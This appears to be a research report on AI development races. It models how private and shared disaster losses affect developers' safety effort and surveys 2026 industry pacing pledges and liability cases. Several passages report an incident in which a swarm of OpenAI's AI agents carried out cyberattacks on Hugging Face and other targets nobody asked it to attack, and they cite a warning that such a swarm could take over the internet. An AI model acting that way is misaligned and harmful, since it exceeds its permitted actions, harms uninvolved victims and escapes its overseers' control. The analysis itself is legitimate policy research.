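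As before, *n* developers have capabilities between 0 and *m*. The one with the highest score (capability minus safety) builds the AI, and that developer's safety level *s* is the chance of success. Enmity is at its maximum, so success is worth 1 to the winner and nothing to its rivals. In this version, a developer whose AI causes a disaster loses *L* in addition to missing the prize, and each rival loses *gL*. At *g* = 0 only the developer bears this loss, while at *g* = 1 each rival loses as much as the developer does. Since success is worth 1, *L* = 3 means a loss three times the value of winning.

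### Working out the equilibrium

Suppose every developer chooses the same *s*, and one considers lowering its own safety by a tiny amount ε. The cut raises its chance of winning by ε/*m*, as in the original model. What a win is worth now depends on the extra loss:

- If the developer wins, it expects *s* − (1 − *s*)*L*.
- If a rival wins, it expects −(1 − *s*)*gL*, because the rival is just as likely to cause a disaster.

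Winning is therefore better than losing by *s* − (1 − *s*)(1 − *g*)*L*.

Against this, the developer would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and its AI is now more likely to fail by ε. Each failure turns a gain of 1 into a loss of *L*, so the expected cost of the cut is ε(1 + *L*)/*n*. In equilibrium the gain and the cost are equal:

[*s* − (1 − *s*)(1 − *g*)*L*]/*m* = (1 + *L*)/*n*

Solving for *s* gives

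*s* = [*m*(1 + *L*)/*n* + (1 − *g*)*L*] / [1 + (1 − *g*)*L*],

or total safety if the formula gives more than 1. Larger changes in safety don't pay either, so this is a full equilibrium.

For two developers and *m* = 0.5, the safety levels are:

| Extra loss *L* | Private (*g* = 0) | Half shared (*g* = 0.5) | Shared (*g* = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
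| 2 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A shared loss raises safety, but by less than a private loss of the same size until both produce total safety. The shared column is the original model in different units, because a shared loss of *L* has the same effect as lowering enmity to 1/(1 + *L*). The extension adds the other two columns.

### Why a private loss does more

The extra loss gives a developer that wins more reason to be careful, and this effect is the same whether or not rivals suffer too. It can also make winning less attractive compared with losing, but only if losing offers some protection from the disaster.

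With a private loss, the formula simplifies to *s* = *m*/*n* + *L*/(1 + *L*). The second term is the safety level at which a winner breaks even. At *L* = 1 that is 0.5, because a winner with an even chance of success is as likely to lose 1 as to gain 1. Below that level a developer would rather lose the race, so competition can't push safety any lower. With a shared loss, the formula is *s* = *m*(1 + *L*)/*n*, which has no such minimum because losing the race doesn't protect a developer from the loss.

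The difference in safety effort between private and shared losses grows with the number of competitors. With five developers and a loss of *L* = 1, each chooses a safety effort of 0.6 if the loss is private, but only 0.2 if it is shared. At *L* = 3, these values rise to 0.85 and 0.4.

Total safety, however, requires *L* to be at least *n*/*m* − 1 in both cases, which is 3 for two developers and 9 for five. If everyone is totally safe, there is no risk of a rival causing a disaster, so a developer considering a first small cut in safety weighs a gain of ε/*m* against an expected loss of ε(1 + *L*)/*n*, neither of which depends on *g*.

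The formula also shows what happens when part of a fixed loss moves from the careless developer to others, a question the supplement by Han and colleagues leaves open. Suppose a disaster in a two-developer race does extra damage of 2. If the careless developer bears all of it, both choose a safety effort of 0.92. If outsiders bear half, both choose 0.75, and if the rival bears half, both choose only 0.5. Moving the loss to a rival reduces safety more than moving it to outsiders, because a developer that fears its rival's disaster has a reason to win the race itself, and it wins more often by taking less care.

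### Bearing a share of the harm to outsiders

Now suppose a disaster costs people outside the race *X*, and the developer that caused it bears a share *q* of that loss, perhaps by paying compensation. Rivals lose nothing extra. Then *L* = *qX*, and two developers with *m* = 0.5 choose these safety levels:

| Share *q* the developer bears | *X* = 1 | *X* = 10 | *X* = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
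| 1% | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.75 |
| 5% | 0.30 | 0.58 | 1 |
| 10% | 0.34 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 30% | 0.48 | 1 | 1 |

(The developer also loses its winnings, so its internalized share of everything lost is slightly higher than *q*. At *X* = 10 and *q* = 10%, it bears 2 out of 11, or 18%.)

At *X* = 10, bearing the first 5% of the loss raises a developer's safety by 0.33, the next 5% by 0.17, and the next 20% by only 0.25. The first few percent matter most because a developer compares its own loss with the prize, however large the harm to everyone else. When the total harm is a hundred times the prize, a developer that bears 1% of it loses as much as the prize is worth, which raises the break-even safety level from 0 to 0.5, and bearing another 1% raises it only to 0.67.

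This suggests that developers' behaviour could change without their bearing the whole loss, though even a small share of an enormous loss is a lot of money. To reach total safety, each of two developers has to stand to lose three times the value of winning, in addition to the winnings themselves. If winning is worth $1 trillion, that is another $3 trillion. A company that owns nothing except its prospects in the race has an *L* of zero no matter how many people its AI harms, unless its managers fear for themselves or care about others.

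A developer may also bear almost none of the loss from ordinary harms. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to their source. Its examples include sexual images of people made without their consent, which cause the victims psychological and social harm that the product's price does not reflect.

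In Gan's main example, by contrast, labs that count less than about a quarter of their combined loss are already going as fast as they can, so counting slightly more doesn't change their speed. In the extension, developers always keep some safety and can respond to any increase in *L*. The first few percent of the loss matter most only if developers aren't already going as fast as they can.

### Why the models reach different conclusions

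Whether a disaster also harms rivals makes no difference in the first row of the safety table or in the short races of Han and colleagues, because a developer that loses the race has little or nothing left to lose.

When the losers still have something to lose, sharing the loss encourages carelessness in the extension, as Han and colleagues found for long races. Their result reverses if careless rivals can also ruin each other. The extension's result does not, because each developer takes its rivals' safety as given and considers only what its own choice changes, rather than imitating whoever is doing better.

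The formula shows the cancellation found in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. If the loss is fully shared, winning is better than losing by just *s*, and *L* drops out of the comparison. But *L* still makes cutting safety worse for the developer, because its own care determines how often its victories end in disaster. Tan's players have no such control because they choose only when to deploy, although Tan mentions in a footnote that investing in safety research would be another response to a larger loss.

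The RAND model by Abraham and colleagues has two equilibria at high risk because a single accelerating country creates the whole danger, so holding back alone is pointless. In the extension, being careful benefits a developer whenever it wins, whatever its rivals do. The symmetric equilibrium is therefore unique, and developers don't need to trust each other to reach it. But if the loss is shared and only moderately large, that equilibrium is still dangerous. Fudenberg and Koh likewise find a single outcome at the low end of their range of hazards. If firms also discount the future in a certain way, perpetual racing is the only equilibrium outcome for two firms that start level with safety, even if they can threaten to punish each other.

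Gan's claim that the prize matters more than the neglected losses also has a counterpart here. *L* is the loss divided by the value of winning, so halving the prize doubles *L*, just as doubling the loss would. With two developers and *L* initially 1, halving the prize raises each developer's safety from 0.75 to 0.92 if the loss is private and from 0.5 to 0.75 if it is shared.

The windfall pledge studied by Bova and colleagues reduces the prize in a slightly different way, because the losers also value the donations. Suppose the winner gives away half its profits, and every firm values a donated dollar at 60 cents. Success is then worth 0.8 to the winner and 0.3 to the loser. With no extra loss, the pledge raises the safety of two developers from 0.25 to 0.4. It also lowers the extra loss needed for total safety from 3 to 1.2.

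### Racing at an expected loss

When a disaster would make both developers lose 1, each chooses a safety level of 0.5. Each then has a one-in-four chance of winning safely and a one-in-two chance of disaster, for an expected payoff of 0.25 − 0.5 = −0.25. They race even though both would be better off if neither did.

If one developer withdrew, its rival would be certain to win and could choose full safety. The developer that withdrew would then get a payoff of 0. But if the rival kept its safety at 0.5, perhaps because it was slow to change its plans, the developer that withdrew would expect −0.5, which is worse than racing.

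The expected payoff is negative for any shared loss between about 0.2 and 2.3. This range resembles Tan's suicide region, and it exists here even though developers can choose their safety. Unlike Tan's region, it ends as the loss grows. At *L* = 3, both developers are totally safe and each expects a payoff of 0.5. With a private loss of 1, each expects 0.25 and does better to race than to withdraw.

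### What the developers know

The calculation assumes that no developer knows anyone's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues also solve their model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas cover the shared loss, and the same reasoning gives results for the private one. With two developers, *m* = 0.5 and *L* = 3, the chances of disaster are:

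| What each developer knows | Private loss | Shared loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 8% | 73% |
| Everyone's | 10% | 42% |

When the loss is shared, a developer holds back from cutting safety only because it might win without doing so. A developer that knows it is weak would rarely win that way, so it cuts safety deeply to have a chance, and stronger rivals then cut theirs to stay ahead. With a private loss of 3, even a weak developer does not want to win with a safety level below 0.75. The finding that a large enough loss produces total safety, whoever else bears it, therefore depends on developers not knowing how strong they are relative to their rivals. Real developers do know, because they can read each other's benchmark scores.

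In the extension, the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, generalise the model of Armstrong and colleagues to a race between two states in which the one with the lower score may still win. They call a race decisive if a small lead makes victory very likely. When states know nobody's capability or only their own, more decisive races, in which luck matters less, are always more dangerous, unless there is no risk at all.

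Their formula for states that know nobody's capability fits easily into the extension, since luck has the same effect as a larger *m*. If a lead of 0.1 gives only a 62% chance of winning, *m* = 0.5 has the same effect as *m* = 0.98 would without luck. Safety without extra loss is then 0.49 instead of 0.25, and full safety requires an *L* of about 1 instead of 3.

Emery-Xu and colleagues think races tend to become more decisive as research matures. Physicists were still publishing important results on nuclear fission in 1939 and 1940, when estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from a pound to 44 tons. By 1942 the path was much clearer, and the American government spent far more on speed. If AI development follows the same course, the loss needed to keep developers careful will be highest near the end.

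### Unequal losses and dangerous losers

The developers in the extension all face the same loss. If only one of the two developers in the main example faces a private loss of 1, it chooses a safety level of 0.68, less than the 0.75 it would choose if its rival faced the same loss. But the rival raises its own safety from 0.25 to 0.53, because it no longer has to cut safety as much to win. The chance of disaster falls from 75% to 43%, compared with 25% if both face the loss. However, the developer that doesn't face the loss wins three times out of four.

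Emery-Xu and colleagues find a similar pattern between governments. They expect democracies to be more averse to disasters than autocracies are, and in their model a democracy chooses less safety against an autocracy than against another democracy. They find that safety rises or stays the same as the average loss from a disaster increases.

*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) comes closest to the shared version of the extension. Its players buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety, and each player loses an amount *d* in a disaster, whoever caused it. When players differ in *d*, giving cheaper computing power to the one with more to lose can backfire. In one example, one player's *d* is twice the other's, and halving the price for the player with less to lose improves safety more than halving it for the other. The player with less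 to lose is more likely to skimp on safety when it falls behind, and the subsidy eases the pressure to do so.

Jensen and colleagues also consider races in which a losing player's AI can cause the disaster. In the extension, only the winner's AI can, so a developer's care has no effect if it loses. By their payoff formula, if five equal players each face a shared loss of 3 and only the winner can cause a disaster, a small improvement in one player's chance of avoiding a disaster is worth 0.8 times its size. If every player can cause one, the improvement is worth 3.2 times its size, multiplied by the chance that none of the other four does. A shared loss gives developers more reason for care when losing projects are dangerous too, unless the others are so reckless that a disaster is likely anyway.

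Emery-Xu and colleagues reach the opposite result with a different assumption. In one version of their model, the outcome depends on a weighted average of the winner's and the loser's safety. At full enmity, and when states know nobody's capability, safety effort is proportional to the winner's weight. If the two weights are equal, effort is half what it would be if only the winner's safety counted. The states face no extra loss from a catastrophe, and a state that loses the race gains nothing from a safe outcome, so states have no reason to make an effort that would matter only if they lost.

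### Time, money and entry

In the extension, the only downside of safety for a developer is falling behind in the race, and nobody gains from having AI sooner. Total safety is therefore always best for the developers as a group, which it might not be if safety were expensive or delay led to deaths. In the extension, developers also know exactly how likely their AI is to fail. A developer that overestimated its own safety would respond less to any loss, private or shared.

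The race in the model has a single round, so developers can't watch each other, catch up or retaliate. Stafford and colleagues find that a laggard may wait to use a risky technology until after catching up. A single choice of *s* can't represent this change in behaviour.

The number of developers is also fixed. Emery-Xu and colleagues list this as a limitation of their model and note that most states have never invested in a nuclear weapons programme. In the extension, a large private loss makes racing more attractive because disasters become much rarer. With two developers, each one's expected payoff rises from 0.125 with no extra loss to 0.25 with a private loss of 1. If three more developers joined as a result, safety would fall from 0.75 to 0.6.

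## What a developer expects to happen if it holds back

If a disaster would ruin every competitor, a developer that holds back trades some of its chance of winning for a lower risk of disaster. How much the risk falls depends on its rivals. Tan assumes that they would deploy an equally dangerous AI anyway, while in Fudenberg and Koh's model a leader that slows down makes both firms safer. The two views of shared loss disagree mainly about how much holding back reduces the risk, and much less about how bad a catastrophe would be.

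Suppose that two developers each have a project with a 10% chance of causing a disaster, and one of them considers giving its project up:

| What the developer expects | Risk if both go ahead | Risk if it holds back |
|---|---|---|
| The projects can fail independently, and the rival continues | 19% | 10% |
| Either both projects would fail or neither would, and the rival continues | 10% | 10% |
| The rival stops too | 10% or 19% | 0% |

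If failures are independent, a developer that holds back removes almost half the danger. It removes less when there are more projects. With five such projects the total risk is 41%, and one developer can lower it only to 34%. Holding back alone doesn't reduce the danger if the projects share a flaw, or if only the winner of the race deploys its AI and the rival would win instead. The effect in Gan's model is in between, because a lab that slows down removes its own part of the danger but its rivals hardly slow down in response.

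But even a small chance that the rival will follow can justify holding back if the disaster is bad enough. Suppose the projects share a flaw, so that only the rival's response matters, and that the developer loses 1 by holding back whether or not the rival follows. If the developer would lose 20 in a disaster, it should hold back when it sees at least a 50% chance that the rival will stop too. If it would lose 100, a 10% chance is enough. The claim that no shared loss, however large, restrains anyone requires assuming that holding back has practically no effect on the rival and removes no separate danger. The opposite claim requires only one of these effects to be reasonably large, but a large loss doesn't guarantee either.

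### Experiments with a common loss

Researchers have tested how people behave when they share a loss, mostly in games about climate change. The best known is the collective-risk game that Milinski and colleagues published in 2008. Six players each start with €40. In each of ten rounds, they can put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund, and they see what the others gave in the previous round. If the fund reaches €120, the players keep the money they did not contribute, and the researchers spend the fund on a newspaper advertisement about climate change. If it falls short, the players have a 90%, 50% or 10% chance of losing everything they have left, depending on the group.

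A player who gives €2 every round ends up with €20 if the group succeeds. The alternative is for everyone to give nothing and take the risk:

| Risk if the group misses the target | Each player's money if all give €20 | Expected money if all give nothing | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €20 | €4 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €20 | €36 | 0 of 10 |

The failures at 10% are sensible, because the players were better off taking the risk. At 50% they had nothing to gain on average by reaching the target. They had a strong common interest in succeeding only at 90%, and half the groups still failed. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, which repeats the 90% version, also treats the failures at 90% as the main result of the original experiment.

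The 90% game has the same structure as the races in which restraint and racing are both stable. If the other five players give €20 each, the sixth does best to give €20 too. If they give nothing, the sixth does best to give nothing, because one person's €40 cannot reach the target.

The groups that failed did not generally give up, however. According to *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma*, contributions rose when the risk was high, but most groups missed the target by a small margin. That is the worst way to fail, since the players contribute nearly enough to meet the target and still face the loss. It also differs from the failure in Tan's model, because players who thought their restraint was futile would have kept their money, while these players seem to have hoped that somebody else would pay the last few euros.

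*Climate Negotiations Under Scientific Uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) compared groups that knew exactly how much they had to contribute to avoid a catastrophe with groups that knew only the range that amount lay in. Groups that knew the exact amount usually avoided the catastrophe. The others contributed far too little and almost always suffered it. Uncertainty about the size of the loss did much less harm.

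The 90% game can show why. Suppose the target is equally likely to be any amount from €60 to €180, and the other five players give €20 each. If the sixth player also gives €20, the group has a one in two chance of reaching the target, and the player keeps €11 on average. Giving nothing lowers that chance to one in three but leaves the player with twice as much money to keep, for an average of €16. If the target were known to be €120, the player's €20 would decide whether the group succeeded, and the player would keep a certain €20 by giving it or an average of €4 by withholding it. When the target is uncertain, the same €20 only modestly improves the group's odds, which isn't enough to make up for what the player gives away.

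This is bad news for AI companies because, unlike the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model, they don't know at what level of capability AI becomes catastrophic. They also disagree about where that threshold is and how fast safety research is moving it.

Talking may help. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* tested groups of 3, 7 and 11 people in a similar game, in which a group reached its target if everyone gave half their money. Letting some groups exchange minimal messages about how they felt and what they expected reversed the inaction.

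In the AI race experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han, a disaster harmed only the winner, so it did not test a common loss.

### From students to AI companies

Milinski's players were students with €40 each, so their success rates are weak evidence of how often AI companies would cooperate. The failures are more informative because the players were equals with a clear target, could see each other's contributions, and, at 90% risk, stood to gain a great deal from cooperating. Half of the groups facing that risk still failed, so a common interest in avoiding disaster is not enough by itself to ensure cooperation.

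AI companies have some advantages over the students. There are only a few leading companies, their heads know each other and can talk for years, and they can ask a government to impose a rule on all of them. An executive who expects to die also has much more to lose than a student with €40 at stake.

In other ways the companies' position is worse. A student in the climate game who gives nothing saves at most €40 and wins nothing at the others' expense, but a company that speeds up while its rivals hold back may win most of an enormous market. Its rivals may not notice in time, because they can't see its unreleased models the way the students could see each other's contributions. Unlike a student, a chief executive also has to consider investors and staff, some of whom may want to go faster and some of whom may quit unless the company slows down.

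### What company leaders said in 2026

In his September essay, Amodei gave two reasons for pacing. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents carried out cyberattacks on targets that nobody had asked it to attack. The damage was small, but Amodei thought that in 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm might be able to take over the whole internet. He wrote that every leading company should act as if the incident had happened to it.

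That comes close to treating the loss as shared, and the remedy Amodei proposed relied mostly on joint action. He argued that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work while preserving their commercial advantage and the United States' lead. He added that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult.

Other company heads agreed quickly. Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, reported Sam Altman's support on the same day, September 12. Within nine hours the four biggest AI labs had endorsed a slower pace, according to Berkowitz's *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026). Fudenberg and Koh also list Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI among the supporters, and by late September had counted more than 1,300 signatures on the open letter AI company employees started in July.

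Statements like these require little sacrifice, though one researcher did make a sacrifice for his. Jacob Coxon, who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, left the industry days before Amodei's essay and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026).

On September 29, 17 days after the essay, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* (Free Press Journal, 2026) uses the phrase "morally binding" in its headline. According to *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (Open Magazine,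 2026), the White House was considering whether to give the terms legal force.

Gan points out that the accord sets no penalties and does not address how fast the companies develop AI. The companies signed it even though their heads had just asked for a slower pace. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves". The accord's audits could still be useful later, since any agreement on speed would need a way to verify what rivals are doing.

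### What Anthropic has done alone

Anthropic has taken several steps that required some sacrifice. It has begun working with embedded evaluators, as Amodei promised in September. It has also paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures can keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

On November 30, Amodei (2026) announced a more direct form of restraint in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from theft and to improve its alignment. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that no incident prompted the decision.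 Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. A reader commenting on StanislavKrym's LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) adds that the company is moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety work.

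Amodei calls six weeks very substantial, because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that the 14-day wait gains much less time. In the AI Futures Project's model, it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. If Anthropic kept up the wait throughout the takeoff, the full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later.

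The two descriptions of the delay imply very different losses for Anthropic. In Gan's main example, arriving a month late reduces a lab's expected payoff by 2.75%. By that measure, Anthropic loses almost 4% if the delay sets it back by the full six weeks, but only about 0.2% if it is set back by two or three days, which also removes correspondingly little risk. Anthropic also gets some of the benefit, since better security makes it harder for a competitor to steal its model.

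Pausing releases is an even weaker form of restraint if the firm keeps training in secret, because hiding its capabilities lets it build a larger lead before its rival responds. Evaluators embedded in the firm could reduce this problem if they tell outsiders enough about what it has built.

### Why nobody has stopped

The leaders want joint limits, and none of them has stopped alone. This behavior fits both a coordination game, in which they need only trust each other, and a prisoner's dilemma. Schelling's hockey players were in a prisoner's dilemma, and they also wanted a rule that bound everyone. The two games would differ in whether the companies kept to a shared limit without enforcement, but the companies have not yet agreed on any limit to their speed.

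The waiting periods give a rough idea of how much more restraint a company will accept if its rivals have to match it. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days at first, while Anthropic is trying 14 days on its own. By this measure, it is willing to hold back about four to six times as long under a common rule. The comparison isn't exact, because the 14 days are an experiment and Anthropic may extend them. But it fits models in which a developer values its own restraint, though much less than restraint by everyone. If Anthropic thought restraining itself alone was useless, it would have little reason to wait even 14 days, except to help its reputation or try out the method.

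Amodei expects other American companies to follow a good example, in what he calls a race to the top, but he does not expect this of authoritarian states. When recruits join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he finds that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He writes that stopping is "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He therefore has reason to take small steps that American rivals might copy, and to refuse a full stop that he thinks China would exploit.

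Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that the example works so well. To lead a race to the top, Anthropic also has to stay near the front of the race to superintelligence, which encourages its rivals to go faster. Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing against its own interests and sometimes doesn't.

Lifland also disagrees with Amodei about China. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try hard to negotiate a slowdown. He would resume only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as possible without losing. In effect, he thinks China is likely enough to follow that a pause is worth trying, and that the United States can take the risk because it could start again.

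Distrust of rivals may not fully explain the companies' behaviour. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks "very small", and that an extra year or two for alignment work could greatly reduce them. Lifland thinks making the risks very small would require many years of slowdown. A leader who shares Amodei's view has less reason to stop, even if every rival would stop too. Similarly, firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model prefer to race when the hazard is low. The leaders may also have other motives for wanting rules. Fudenberg and Koh cite critics who warn that government intervention could mainly protect the companies already in front.

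## How much of the loss developers bear in accidents, misuse and loss of control

Race models assume who bears the loss from a disaster without estimating the developer's actual share. For industrial accidents, what companies have paid gives a rough estimate of that share. Records for AI misuse are much less complete. There are none for a catastrophic loss of control, and the best estimate comes from counting who would die.

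A fine adds to the company's loss but not to the total loss, because the government gains what the company pays. A heavily fined company can therefore bear more than 100% of the total loss. A fall in the share price mostly reflects the payments that investors expect, so adding it to those payments would count the same loss twice. For example, the oil company BP's market value fell by nearly $9 billion on the day in September 2014 when a judge ruled that it had been grossly negligent, exposing it to as much as $18 billion in fines, according to Associated Press' *BP's Gulf Oil Spill Costs Nearly $50B* (2014).

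The estimates below also count deaths, valuing each life at about $10 million. US agencies use this figure when they write safety rules, and *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) applies it to AI. The percentages and ranges for the internalized share, meaning the share of the loss that developers bear, are this report's own.

### What four companies paid for accidents

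In April 2010 one of BP's wells blew out in the Gulf of Mexico, sinking the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig. Eleven workers died and oil flowed for 87 days. BP later put its total cost at $61.6 billion, or $44 billion after tax deductions (Claims Journal, 2016). Fines were a fairly small part of this. NOAA, the US ocean agency, lists a $4 billion criminal fine, and Fortune (2015) reports a $5.5 billion penalty in a later settlement. That leaves about $52 billion for cleanup, restoration and compensation.

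The total damage is harder to estimate. *Economists Price BP Oil Spill Damage to Natural Resources at $17.2 Billion* (Kiderra, 2017) describes a study that reached this figure by asking people what they would pay to prevent another such spill. According to WorkBoat, the average answer was $153 in extra taxes. If BP's $52 billion covered all the damage, including the harm to nature, BP bore about 118% of the loss, because it also paid fines. If the $17.2 billion came on top, the total was about $69 billion and BP bore 89% of it, or 63% after tax deductions, which shifted part of the cost to taxpayers. The rig's owner, Transocean, and the contractor Halliburton also paid billions, which would lower BP's share slightly.

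BP was worth about $180 billion before the spill and lost a third of that, according to DeSmog's *BP Announces Final Estimate Of Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill* (2016). That loss of about $60 billion is close to BP's own estimate of its costs. So BP paid for most of the damage, perhaps all of it, but lost only a third of its value. Other oil companies also lost money because the US government suspended deepwater drilling in the Gulf for several months.

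The 2011 Fukushima nuclear disaster cost far more than the plant's owner, Tepco, was worth. In 2016 Japan's trade ministry put the cost at ¥21.5 trillion and assigned about ¥16 trillion of it, or 74%, to Tepco. But the stock market had valued the company at only a little over ¥3 trillion before the accident, so its shareholders could lose at most about 16% of the total. The government took control of Tepco and kept it in business with public money. Rival power companies had to contribute to the compensation. They also lost the use of their own reactors, with none running anywhere in Japan for almost two years from September 2013.

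Fines were a small part of what Boeing lost over the 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, and regulators around the world grounded the model. In January 2020 Boeing estimated its costs at $18.6 billion, mostly for compensating airlines and for disrupted production. Its 2021 settlement with the US Justice Department included a $500 million fund for the victims' families and a criminal penalty of $244 million, about 1% of what the crashes cost the company. If each life is valued at $10 million, the deaths add a loss of $3.5 billion, and Boeing bore nearly 90% of the combined total. Almost all the pressure on Boeing came from the grounding and from angry customers, while Airbus, its main rival, kept delivering planes.

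The closest case to AI is Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. In October 2023, one of its cars in San Francisco hit a pedestrian whom another car had just struck, and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise reportedly paid her between $8 million and $12 million, and it paid about $2 million in fines. California suspended its permits, and in December 2024 General Motors gave up on robotaxis after investing more than $10 billion. General Motors also blamed the cost of expansion and growing competition, so the crash doesn't explain the whole loss. Cruise's rival Waymo continued to expand.

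| | Fines | Compensation and other costs | Lost market value | Share of total loss borne | Effect on rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BP | About $9.5 billion | About $52 billion | About $60 billion | 63% to 118% | Drilling suspended for months |
| Tepco | None of comparable size | About ¥16 trillion assigned | Most of ¥3 trillion | 74% on paper, at most 16% for shareholders | Reactors shut, shared compensation |
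| Boeing | $0.24 billion | About $19 billion | About $27 billion in two days | Nearly 90% | Little harm, some gain |
| Cruise | About $2 million | $8 million to $12 million, plus the lost business | No shares of its own on the stock market | Close to 100% | Little harm, some gain |

All four accidents were conspicuous, and the victims knew who had hurt them. Harm from AI is often harder to trace. Halving the lowest of BP's figures to allow for this gives a range of roughly 30% to 100% for the share of the loss a developer bears in a visible AI accident that it can afford to pay for. If the accident costs more than the company is worth, the share is lower, as it was for Tepco's shareholders.

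### What AI companies have paid so far

In August 2025 a Miami jury found Tesla partly responsible for a crash in which a car using its Autopilot driver-assistance system killed a young woman and badly injured her boyfriend. The jury put the harm at $129 million and assigned Tesla a third of it, about $43 million, because the driver was also at fault. It added $200 million to punish the company. If Tesla paid the full award of about $243 million, it would bear 188% of the harm. But if only one such crash in ten led to an award like this and the others cost Tesla nothing, it would bear about 19% of the harm on average.

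Stan (2026), in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*, reports that the chatbot company Character.AI has settled for an undisclosed sum. More than 20 lawsuits were pending against OpenAI by June 2026, including one from Florida that seeks to hold Sam Altman personally liable and could bring penalties in the billions. Stan compares these lawsuits with cases against social media companies, which have led to verdicts of $375 million. Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors in 2025 concerned pirated books rather than the safety of its models.

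*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes 13 more complaints that states and private plaintiffs filed against OpenAI in two days in October. Eight came from state attorneys general, who mainly accuse the company of making unfounded safety claims. The alleged harms range from encouraging suicide to bad tax advice. Iowa's complaint includes a separate count over the testing of autonomous agents.

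The July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents was a newer kind of accident. Hugging Face's head, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI for full records of the agents' actions and $100 million worth of computing power to help researchers build defences. OpenAI had agreed to neither by July 27 (Constantin, 2026, *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI*). Delangue presented the attack as a problem for the whole field, according to TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack*, while some security researchers blamed a badly configured test environment. Novak (2026), in *Hugging Face Doesn't Want to Sue OpenAI. It Does Want $100 Million*, thinks Delangue was also hinting that his company was too small to fight the leading AI developers in court. A victim in that position may accept compensation worth much less than the damage it suffered.

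In September others did sue over the attack, asking a court to stop OpenAI's agents from hacking again. OpenAI says the suit has no merit (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). The company also faces inquiries by a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several states. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, worry that investigators who call the agents "rogue" are helping the company defend itself. They see a series of ordinary management failures, including a decision to resume the tests on July 7, two days after an alert had revealed a serious compromise. The dispute is partly about the internalized share, because the less foreseeable the attack seems, the more easily OpenAI can leave the cost with the victims.

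The accident threatened OpenAI's rivals as well. Within days, Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and others had signed a letter urging the US government not to ban open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Perrigo (2026) reports in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* that many people expected such models to catch up with the ones that had carried out the attack. A ban would have caused losses for companies that had no part in the accident, much as the suspension of drilling in the Gulf did.

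### Why misuse costs a developer less

When a criminal uses an AI system to harm someone, courts will usually blame the criminal first, and they may decide that the developer owes nothing. The criminal can also hide which AI system helped, or whether one helped at all. The developer can argue, often correctly, that if it had refused to help, the criminal would have used a rival's model or a search engine.

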